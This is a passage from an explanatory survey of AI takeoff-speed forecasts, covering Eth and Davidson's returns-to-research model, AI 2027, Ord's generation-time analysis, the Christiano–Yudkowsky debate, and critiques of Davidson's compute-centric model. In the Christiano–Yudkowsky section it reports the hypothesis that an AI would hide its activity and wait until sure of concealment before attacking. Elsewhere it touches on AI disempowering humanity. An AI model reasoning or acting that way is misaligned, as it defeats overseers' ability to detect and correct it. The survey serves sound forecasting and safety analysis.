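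Eth and Davidson start from AI that can do every task in AI research. Training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has enough chips to run many copies. In early 2025 they estimated that it could probably run hundreds of thousands, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first such systems might be very inefficient. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But Eth and Davidson expect that stage to be short, because they estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every six months.

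They guess that with so many more researchers, software might double in quality every month when AI first takes over the research. A doubling means any improvement that adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. Their main question is whether the second doubling would take more or less than a month.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, a week after Eth and Davidson's report, tells a story, with dates, of how superhuman AI might arrive. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 the public tries AI assistants that can order a burrito but often make mistakes, while less visible agents start to change programming and research. In late 2025 OpenBrain is building the world's biggest data centres. Training its Agent-1 model takes 4 × 10^27 operations,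 200 times as many as GPT-4. Superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and the story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one with a slowdown.

Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. People took the scenario seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written a similar one in 2021, in which he correctly predicted $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports.

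Many readers took 2027 to be the authors' prediction for when AGI would arrive. In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. AGI could arrive decades from now but can't arrive in the past, so forecasts typically have a long tail of later dates. This tail can make the median later than the most likely year.

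A scenario like this is useful because people can check it against events. But it isn't evidence that software can improve quickly, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. Eth and Davidson's model provides better evidence about the feedback loop.

### What *r* means

Eth and Davidson begin with a toy model in which AIs write research papers, and enough papers double the number of AIs that the chips can run. At first, one AI writes one paper a month. The first doubling requires two papers, so it takes two months.

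If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them would take 8 months in total.

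Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether they get harder faster than the workforce grows, and Eth and Davidson measure this with a single number, *r*. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever put into it doubles once. The effect on speed follows in three steps:

1. One doubling of software takes 1/*r* doublings of total effort, so total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
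2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last.
3. The AI workforce is twice as productive by then, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

For example, let *r* be 2 and suppose researchers have put in 100 units of effort so far. The next doubling requires about 41 more units, for a total of 141, and the one after that requires another 59, for a total of 200. The second doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the first, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes 0.71 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month.

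| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Second to fifth doublings, in days | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 61, 122, 243, 487 | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 41, 55, 74, 100 | Never |
| 1 | The same | 30, 30, 30, 30 | Never |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 22, 15, 11, 8 | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 19, 12, 8, 5 | 2.7 months |

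Progress would still be quick for a while if *r* were 0.7. Software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson think is similar to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems from software and hardware together. This would happen when AI could already run its own research.

Nobody expects infinitely many doublings. With *r* at 2, the twentieth would take less than an hour, and the speed of signals inside a computer limits how short a doubling can be. A fixed set of chips can also run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best. As software gets close to that best program, *r* falls below 1 and eventually reaches zero.

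*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a real example of an accelerating series. Starting from the year 0, successive doublings of the human population took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth then slowed, though extending the series would have predicted an infinite population within decades. Even so, the population grew 32-fold before growth slowed.

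AI software could be a long way from its limits. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and the age of 30. The largest AI systems of early 2025 took nearly 10^26 operations to train and still couldn't do everything an adult can. Estimates for the brain could be badly wrong, but they suggest that AI could learn much more efficiently.

The model's most basic assumption is that each doubling of effort produces a fixed number of doublings in quality. In an appendix, Eth and Davidson defend this by pointing out that researchers find the easy ideas first, and that a typical idea improves software by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. The costs of transistors and solar panels have followed a similar pattern for decades, falling by a steady percentage each time total production doubled. Eth and Davidson admit that this evidence is indirect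 and that an error in the assumption could overturn their whole analysis.

### Estimating *r*

Human researchers already improve AI software, so people can estimate *r* before AI takes over the job. The estimate is the doubling time of total research effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency. If effort doubled every 12 months and efficiency every 9, *r* would be about 1.3.

Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated *r* more carefully for image recognition between 2012 and 2022. It measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field, and its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data a game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson made a cruder estimate of 4 for algorithms in general,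 based on typical efficiency rising by 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%.

Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures. They thought improvements made after training, such as better scaffolding, might double *r*, and that new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure might double it again. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4 for *r*, which fell to 0.5 to 2 when they held the number of chips fixed. They gave a software intelligence explosion a 30–60% chance if AI automates all AI research, the stock of chips stays fixed and people don't intervene.

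The adjustments matter more than the data, because each is about a factor of two, and halving the image recognition estimate of 1.4 would put it below 1, where progress slows down instead of accelerating. An EA Forum post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also found that *r* could well be above 1 in computer vision, game-playing AI and language models, but with a very wide range of uncertainty. Critics such as Ege Erdil and Ramez Naam doubt that the loop is strong enough for a fast takeoff.

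Davidson and colleagues cite a later central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and give software alone about a 50% chance of producing accelerating progress. They put *r* for chip design at around 4, and say the values for different loops add together. Their chance of acceleration rises to about 75% if AI also designs chips, and to 90% if robots also build the factories. These figures only cover whether progress would accelerate, and a loop that runs through chip factories would start much more slowly.

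Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. Davidson's summary of the paper puts the chance of more than ten years' progress in one year at about 20%.

### Experiments and training runs

Eth and Davidson discuss two things that could block the explosion even if AI did all the thinking. The first is limited computing power for experiments. Past software progress happened while the number of chips was growing quickly, so much of that progress may have come from the added chips. Researchers may also have been finding easy ideas that only worked at each new scale, and with a fixed number of chips there would be no new scales.

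On the other hand, more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Researchers can also learn a lot about large systems from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. It is unclear how much further experiments could be stretched in these ways, and this uncertainty accounts for much of the width of the 0.5–2 range.

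The second is training time. A leading model can take months to train and can't help with research until it is finished. But if a better method makes training 30 times more efficient, a company could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a system ten times larger. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the one before, an infinite series of runs would take 20 months in total. At 75%, it would take 8 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it. In a separate model by Davidson, the wait for strongly superhuman AI is one to three times as long as it would be without this delay.

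A fast takeoff requires *r* to stay above 1 even after the company uses part of every gain to shorten its training runs, and the runs must keep getting shorter.

### Ord on the time around the loop

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) focuses on this second condition. Most models of an intelligence explosion treat AI as improving continuously. In practice it improves in steps, because somebody has to design, build and start using each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

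In a continuous model like Eth and Davidson's, growth that is faster than exponential always heads for a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve becomes infinitely high. Ord shows that this is not always true when progress comes in steps. A finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity, so the loop must run infinitely many times before some date to reach an asymptote. This requires the generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite.

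If the generation times are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they sum to 1. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum grows without limit and there is no asymptote, however large each improvement is. When the generation times shrink fast enough, even small improvements produce an asymptote, as long as the improvements add up without limit.

Eth and Davidson's formula gives the doubling time, which is easy to confuse with the generation time. If a company releases a new system every month and each improves on the last by a larger factor, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at a month. Growth is then faster than exponential but never reaches an asymptote. Ord thinks this should be the default expectation, because generation times almost certainly can't get arbitrarily close to zero.

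He also found growth of this kind in continuous models. In the usual ones, the rate of improvement is proportional to ability raised to some power, and any power above 1 gives an asymptote. (Ord also calls this power *r*, but it equals 2 − 1/*r* where *r* is Eth and Davidson's, so when one equals 1, the other does too.) If the rate is instead proportional to ability multiplied by its logarithm, ability grows as an exponential of an exponential. That might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as they gained colleagues.

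This makes an explosion harder to recognise from the data. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern could continue for ever without reaching an asymptote, although someone using the standard models would conclude that it was heading for one. Whether there will be an asymptote depends on how the loop behaves over its entire course, so measuring *r* over a few years cannot settle the question.

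### What survives

Eth and Davidson never claimed that software would become infinitely good, so removing the asymptote doesn't refute them. The next table gives a rough estimate of how much slower the explosion would be in their model if new systems arrived in steps. It again assumes that software would double in the first month if improvements took effect at once, but here the AI workforce improves only when a new system enters service.

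| New systems arrive | *r* = 1.2, after 6 months | *r* = 1.2, after 12 months | *r* = 2, after 6 months | *r* = 2, after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 590-fold | Asymptote at 9 months | Asymptote at 3.4 months | Asymptote at 3.4 months |
| Every month | 46-fold | 43,000-fold | 2,800-fold | Far past any plausible limit |
| Every three months | 12-fold | 290-fold | 25-fold | 430,000-fold |

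For comparison, Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate recent progress, including hardware, at 64-fold a year, or 8-fold in six months. If *r* is 2, the explosion is still dramatic with three months between systems. If *r* is 1.2, the central estimate, progress in the first half-year is only a little faster than recent progress with three months between systems, but there is still an explosion within the year with one month between them. So the generation time can matter as much as *r*, and people have spent much less effort on estimating it. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

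The shortest possible generation time depends on which improvements keep working. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better training run takes months, and rewriting a model's scaffolding takes seconds. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside the scaffolding stays the same. If he is right, a takeoff lasting minutes or days, which is what Bostrom meant by "fast", looks very unlikely. A takeoff lasting months remains possible if *r* is well above 1, or if it is only slightly above 1 and companies can produce new systems quickly.

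In Ord's picture of an explosion, progress starts at its present, human-driven pace. It then speeds up as AI shortens the loop, settles at a much faster but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally levels off at an uncertain height. Many models, including the one Ord analyses most closely, track how efficiently AI does research it can already do. Eth and Davidson try to include new abilities by converting them into equivalent gains in efficiency. However, much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make AI better than people at work that is hard to grade.

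He doesn't think any of this makes automated AI research safe. Even if AI made progress ten times faster with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of advances every year. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each one, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals would be years ahead by today's pace. Cotra thinks that on the fast view a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons technology, which would probably be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else.

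Both models start when AI can do all AI research, so they leave out the earlier years, when weaker systems do part of that research and a growing share of other work. A software explosion would be a fast takeoff in the full sense only if those weaker systems had not transformed society before it began.

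## The case for a slow takeoff

Most people who expect a slow takeoff accept that AI may eventually improve itself very quickly. They think weaker AI will have transformed the world before that happens, and that no single project will get far enough ahead to take everyone by surprise. Robin Hanson defended the second claim in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

Hanson expected AI to arrive the way farming and industry did. In his account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander explains that many people improve many technologies over decades, and each invention gives others something to build on. Gears led to the steam engine, which led to the railway, but industrialisation didn't happen at any one moment. Hanson thought AI would also be messy, with many separate parts. A project that improved one part would still depend on other people for the rest, which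 would make it hard to pull far ahead.

Some of Hanson's expectations now look wrong. He thought the first human-level AIs would be computer copies of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Yudkowsky also cites the Go program AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 as evidence against him. GPT-3 is the biggest problem for Hanson, because training it just to predict text gave it some skill at many different tasks. It is less of a problem for his doubt that a single project would get far ahead of the rest, since several other companies later built similar models.

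### Christiano's argument

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) drops most of Hanson's claims about how AI would be built and relies on two simpler ones. The first is that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes before the best version, because it is easier to make. The second is that an AI slightly worse than a superintelligence would still transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If both claims are true, superintelligence will arrive in a world that AI has already changed enormously.

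Christiano also argued from profit incentives. If it is worth raising some sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much to train a less powerful one that could still transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. If a developer waited to build the more powerful AI, a competitor would probably build the cheaper one first.

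He thinks most technologies have developed like this, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. Much of the essay responds to reasons for thinking AI will be another exception. In 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section, and the table gives the main points.

| Why AI might jump ahead | Christiano's reply | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human brains are much like chimp brains, but only humans built a civilisation. | Evolution wasn't selecting for science, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness. | A few genetic changes still produced very general intelligence, so designs that jump like this exist. |
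| AI might need one crucial insight. | This has been rare in technology, and AI has depended little on single insights so far. | It happened with nuclear weapons, the aeroplane and AlphaFold 2. |
| AI might suddenly become general enough to learn anything. | Developers will make AI general as early as they can, so the first general AIs will be weak. | That is plausible, but a hundred times more computing power could soon make a weak one dangerous. |
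| Powerful AI will spread much faster than today's AI. | AI of middling ability will take a middling time to spread. | Regulators will hold all of it back until an AI can ignore them. |
| AI might start improving itself. | It will be mediocre at this before it is good at it. | It might be mediocre for only a month, or an hour. |

Christiano considers the comparison with chimps the best of these arguments, and Alexander explains why it counts against a slow takeoff. Humans and chimps separated about seven million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of AI's history, counting from 1955, is about one year. At that pace, AI would go from chimp level to human level in a year, and a chimp-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy before then.

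Alexander explains Christiano's reply by imagining a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. This can happen only because the company neglected something obviously useful for years, much as evolution had not selected for the ability to do science. AI companies are unlikely to leave such a large and easy improvement unused.

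Yudkowsky mostly accepts that worse versions come first, but he denies that they have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, Fermi's team had one that almost could, and it was useless as a source of power. Yudkowsky also knows of no earlier company with 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, or any cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. These examples show that Christiano's second claim needs its own evidence, though they don't show that AI will advance suddenly. Christiano's essay makes a good case for the order of events but a weaker one for the length of time between them.

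### The exchange with Yudkowsky

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay, they disagreed about what past jumps had in common. Christiano thought AlphaGo had gained a few years' worth of progress because a large laboratory had entered a field where one programmer could previously hold the record. He expected such jumps to become much harder as AI attracted more money. He put spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions before the end of takeoff, by which point all the cheap ways to get ahead would be gone. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

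Yudkowsky doubted that AI could earn enough to attract such sums. In his view, rich countries have built economies that reject modest improvements. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but then need years to get permission to sell it, so designing it in an hour would hardly help. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and data centres had plenty of room for improvement, and that at least one country would probably build them.

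Christiano also gave a reason to expect the feedback loop to start slowly. If AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly, it will be only slightly larger than the human contribution when it first overtakes it. AI will then be improving itself about as fast as people were already improving it, so the next doubling should take something like a year. Later doublings might take six months and then three, which would still be an intelligence explosion. And if some system could set off an explosion lasting a day, an earlier system would already have set off one lasting a month.

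Yudkowsky said he didn't know how anyone would measure the speed of AI progress. He also pointed out that a small change in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, because it would expect people to catch it, but one that was certain of hiding everything could attack. Even if its abilities had improved smoothly, people outside would see nothing and then a sudden attack.

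Christiano conceded that a fast takeoff was very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly started. The delayed progress could then arrive all at once.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on but found nothing. Christiano expected coding assistants to improve gradually from "crappy" to very useful. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would quickly reach a value of less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him much. Coding assistants did become very useful, but Yudkowsky hadn't predicted otherwise.

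Christiano also thought it very likely that the world economy would grow 10% in some year before AI ended the world, if it ever did. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve, but he could win a bet against it only after everyone was dead. Until then, the two views predict much the same world. Yudkowsky took this to mean that ordinary economic forecasts missed the point. Christiano replied that, in that case, Yudkowsky shouldn't claim past events as victories for his view.

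About three months later, Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on a bet about whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by the middle of the decade. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did. Either result would be very weak evidence about takeoff, because AI would eventually win under steady progress too.

Their disagreement was also smaller than it sounds. Christiano told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The worked example in the discussion of safety work used 10%. With a one-in-three chance instead, an extra year of work is 50 times as valuable in the fast case as in the slow one if returns are logarithmic, and five times as valuable if they are square-root. So someone who accepted Christiano's odds would still have a good reason to prepare for a fast takeoff.

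### Davidson's model

Christiano's essay doesn't estimate how long the worse versions will be around. Davidson tried to estimate this with a 2023 model, which assumes that AI improves smoothly and divides the distance AI has to cover by its speed.

The model measures both in effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If software in 2025 is ten times as efficient as in 2020, each operation counts as ten. For the largest training run,

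effective compute = efficiency of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Effective compute is the product of these three quantities, so their growth adds when measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If software improves by 0.4 orders of magnitude in a year, chips improve by 0.1 and spending grows by 0.5, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude, or tenfold.

The distance is the extra effective compute needed to go from an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to one that can do them all. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. He gets there by combining several weak pieces of evidence:

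- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude.
- Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. Extrapolating "heroically", as Davidson puts it, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points. Training a model that much larger might take 10 to 100 times as much computation, so this suggests a gap of only one or two orders of magnitude.
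- A business has to reorganise its work to automate part of a job. An AI good enough to make this worthwhile might be nearly good enough to do the whole job, which also suggests a small gap.
- AI is much better at some tasks than others. It might automate the tasks that suit it long before it can do the rest, which suggests a large gap. The comparison with brains ignores this.

The speed depends on a feedback loop that starts well before AGI. It works like this:

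1. A larger training run produces an AI that can do more tasks.
2. Once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending rises faster. The share of the world's chips used for the largest training run then roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit.
3. AI takes over part of the research on chips, so each dollar buys more computation. It also takes over part of the research on algorithms, so each operation achieves more.
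4. AI doing other work makes the economy grow, which leaves more money to spend on chips.
5. The next training run therefore uses much more effective compute, and the AI it produces can do still more tasks.

In this model, automating half of research more than doubles its speed. People move to the other half of the tasks, so each of those gets twice as much human effort. AIs also soon far outnumber the people who used to do the automated tasks, and this extra work can speed up research by up to another factor of four, for a total speedup of 2 to 8 times. Automating 20% of research gives a speedup of about 1.25 to 2 times, and automating 75% gives 4 to 64 times. Most of the acceleration comes late, because until then the tasks that still need people hold back the rest.

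Davidson first estimated how long takeoff would take if AI did not speed it up. A simple calculation, four orders of magnitude at 0.5 a year, gave eight years, and a more careful treatment of investment raised this to about twelve. Including AI's contribution to research and growth reduced the estimate to five years.

### Three cases

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, reduce the model to a single division.

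| Case | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Speed, in orders of magnitude a year | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 (about 3,000-fold) | 1.3 (20-fold) | 3.5 / 1.3 = 2.7, or about 3 years |
| Aggressive | 1 (10-fold) | 2 (100-fold) | 1 / 2 = half a year |
| Conservative | 8 (100-million-fold) | 0.5 (3-fold) | 8 / 0.5 = 16 years |

In the median case, better algorithms contribute 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, more spending 0.3 and cheaper computation 0.2. Over the previous decade, the figures were about 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Spending contributes less during takeoff because companies start to run out of money and chips. Algorithms contribute twice as much because AI helps improve them.

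The 3.5 in the table is lower than Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude. One slide gives his median as "~3–4", and the slide with the three cases uses the midpoint, 3.5. The median gap in the full model is lower still, at 3.3 orders of magnitude. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs and rejected combinations which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Large gaps often imply this unless AGI is very hard to train, so rejecting these combinations lowered the median.

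At 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts 2.5 years with a gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude and 3.1 years with a gap of 4, so the choice of gap makes little difference. The assumed speed matters more. With Davidson's best guess for every input, the full model takes five years to cross four orders of magnitude, an average of 0.8 a year. The median of the 10,000 runs is shorter, at 2.9 years, partly because of the smaller gap and partly because some runs assume that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

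### How slow is this?

Davidson then adjusted the results for things the model leaves out. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives these probabilities for the length of takeoff, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100:

- under three months: about 10%
- under one year: about 25%
- under three years: about 50%
- under ten years: about 80%

Although Davidson's model assumes smooth progress, he gives a 25% chance to a takeoff of less than a year. He puts the chance at about 15% even if progress is continuous, and the possibility of a sudden jump adds the rest. He warns that his probabilities are "not robust" and could easily change.

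These figures count from when AI could automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy. Davidson expects AI research to reach that level sooner. His median estimate is five years from when AI can automate 20% of AI research to when it can automate all of it. People inside AI companies might therefore have a couple of years more warning than everyone else, if they recognise the signs.

Even by Christiano's test, the model's median result is close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. The median doubling time for world output is 8.4 years when AI is five years from being able to automate everything, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. If we interpolate between these figures, output falls just short of doubling in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff would narrowly count as fast. Each figure is a separate median, so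 no single run of the model has to follow this path. The model assumes that businesses use AI as soon as it is ready, and Davidson thinks this makes its growth rates too high.

The model therefore supports the view that a continuous takeoff would be quick more than the view that takeoff would be slow in the everyday sense. It does support Christiano's main point, since AI that could add trillions of dollars a year to the economy usually comes before AGI in the model. But Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before its actual economic effect reaches $3 trillion a year.

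### Criticisms of the model

A critic on the EA Forum found an odd result in the model's code. If you decide that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more training than you thought, but don't change your mind about the easiest 20%, the model makes the easiest tasks even easier. This happens because the code calculates the requirements for every level of automation from two numbers, the requirement for AGI and the size of the gap.

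Davidson's best guesses are that, with 2020 algorithms, automating all tasks takes 10^36 operations and automating 20% takes 10^32. From these, the code calculates that automating 5% takes about 4 × 10^30. If the AGI requirement rises to 10^39 and the gap between 20% and full automation widens to seven orders of magnitude, 20% still takes 10^32, but 5% falls to about 3 × 10^29. AI then reaches the "wake-up" point about two and a half years earlier, without any new evidence about easy tasks. When the critic rewrote the code to prevent this, takeoff in the revised case lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

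Davidson replied that if tasks above the 20% level are close together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too. That is reasonable as a general tendency, and the critic acknowledged it as a drawback of the rewritten version. But someone might learn something about only the hardest tasks, for example that they need an expensive kind of training, and the original model can't represent this.

The same critic thinks some of Davidson's conclusions depend on what the model leaves out. Davidson argued that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is extremely hard to train, because money and AI labour would otherwise close the gap sooner. But AI might automate the easy tasks and then run short of good data for the hard ones. Investors might lose patience and spend less, making takeoff long even if AGI needed only a fairly modest amount of computation. The model doesn't include data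 limits or changes in investors' patience, so we can't use it to estimate how likely this is. Davidson lists both omissions among the model's limitations, and says that including data could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how quickly people could produce more of it.

Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* also cites data quality as one reason AGI will take longer than Davidson thought. Davidson replied that the review made a lot of good points, though he disagreed with parts of it. In the discussion that followed, Kannegieter agreed that synthetic data, which AI generates for training other AI, could help a lot, but he wanted to see that each piece was true to the real world and that the whole collection had the right mix of cases.

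Kannegieter also questioned how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once. The model uses an exponent of 0.7, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.1, it would be only 1.07 times as fast. In the best-guess scenario, lowering the exponent to 0.1 delays full automation by five years. The exponent also matters a great deal for takeoff, because AI would add a huge number of researchers at once. Davidson ranks it among the three most important inputs.

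Another problem is that the model uses a fixed list of tasks from 2020, but automation tends to create new ones. Davidson suggests accounting for this by assuming that unautomated tasks hold back the rest more strongly, and by including the new tasks in the requirement for AGI. The critic objects that the requirement would then depend on which tasks exist when AGI arrives, which is part of what the model is supposed to forecast.

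Most of these criticisms imply a slower takeoff or a less certain estimate. Yudkowsky's objection implies a faster one, since he doesn't expect AI to improve smoothly through the gap. Nobody has produced a clearly better model that would settle these disputes, and one later reader recommended Davidson's as "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff".

### The slow view since 2023

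Davidson's model originally gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks. Many people now expect AGI much sooner, which weakens the model's case for a slow takeoff. If AGI is easier to train than Davidson thought, there is less room for a large gap between weaker AI and AGI. When he lowered the median training requirement for AGI from about 10^36 operations to 10^31, the median date moved to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. Anyone who trusts the model but expects AGI around 2030 should probably expect a takeoff of less than three years.

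Takeoff could also be slow without a large gap before AGI. Cotra describes this possibility in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a version of the 2026 essay that proposed measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. On this view, progress can't keep accelerating if AI improves only its own software. AI and robots must also do the physical work of producing AI, including making the chips, and that work slows the feedback loop.

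In Davidson's model, the years of warning come before AGI. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI, because the efficiency of AI software was already doubling about once a year and AGI would supply more than ten times as much research labour, so he thought the next doubling would take a month or less. In Cotra's slow version, some of the years of warning come after AGI, while the physical part of the loop catches up.

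Whether this happens depends largely on the returns to software research. If they are too low for software progress to keep accelerating by itself, takeoff speed depends on how quickly AI can expand the whole supply chain. This kind of slow takeoff should be easier for outsiders to notice, since Cotra expects physical signs of it even before AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists. She adds that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect that milestone to come later.

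In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that within five to ten years an AI population could survive and grow indefinitely without people. This would require a fully automated supply chain, with AI running the factories, mines and chip plants it depends on, along with the robots that work in them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra about the same idea, the journalist Timothy B. Lee replies that it might never happen.

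## The case for little or no takeoff

Some people expect AI to become very capable within a few years and still expect the world to change gradually. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has guessed that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 40 years, an economy that would otherwise have grown by 2% a year would be about 22% larger than it would have been without AI. That would be a large gain, but it isn't a takeoff by any of the usual definitions.

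Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, shares some of the sceptics' arguments but still expects a takeoff, though a later one. He discussed this with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves an even chance that it comes sooner, so he is much closer to Kokotajlo than to Cowen.

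The philosopher David Thorstad and the technology writer Ramez Naam argue against an intelligence explosion in particular. Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and says he could be wrong about the rest.

### Experiments need chips

Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. He gives a 10–20% chance that, within three years, one will compress about ten years of progress into six months. Automated researchers could do a vast amount of thinking, but testing their ideas requires experiments, which also need chips.

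If thought and experiments matter equally and multiply, research effort is the square root of the product of labour and the computing power for experiments. A hundredfold increase in labour with the same chips then raises research effort tenfold. If instead every idea needs its own experiment and the chips are already fully occupied, the extra labour adds nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a formula that covers both cases and everything between them. With equal weights on labour *L* and experimental computing power *K*, it is

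research effort = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. The next table shows research effort as a multiple of its starting level when *K* stays fixed.

| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Upper limit |
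|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 (the square root) | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

If σ is above 1, labour can eventually make up for the missing chips, and an explosion is possible if the returns to software research, *r*, are above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, *r* has to be above 2. This is equivalent to halving *r*, as Eth and Davidson did to allow for a fixed number of chips. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier, and in that case human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

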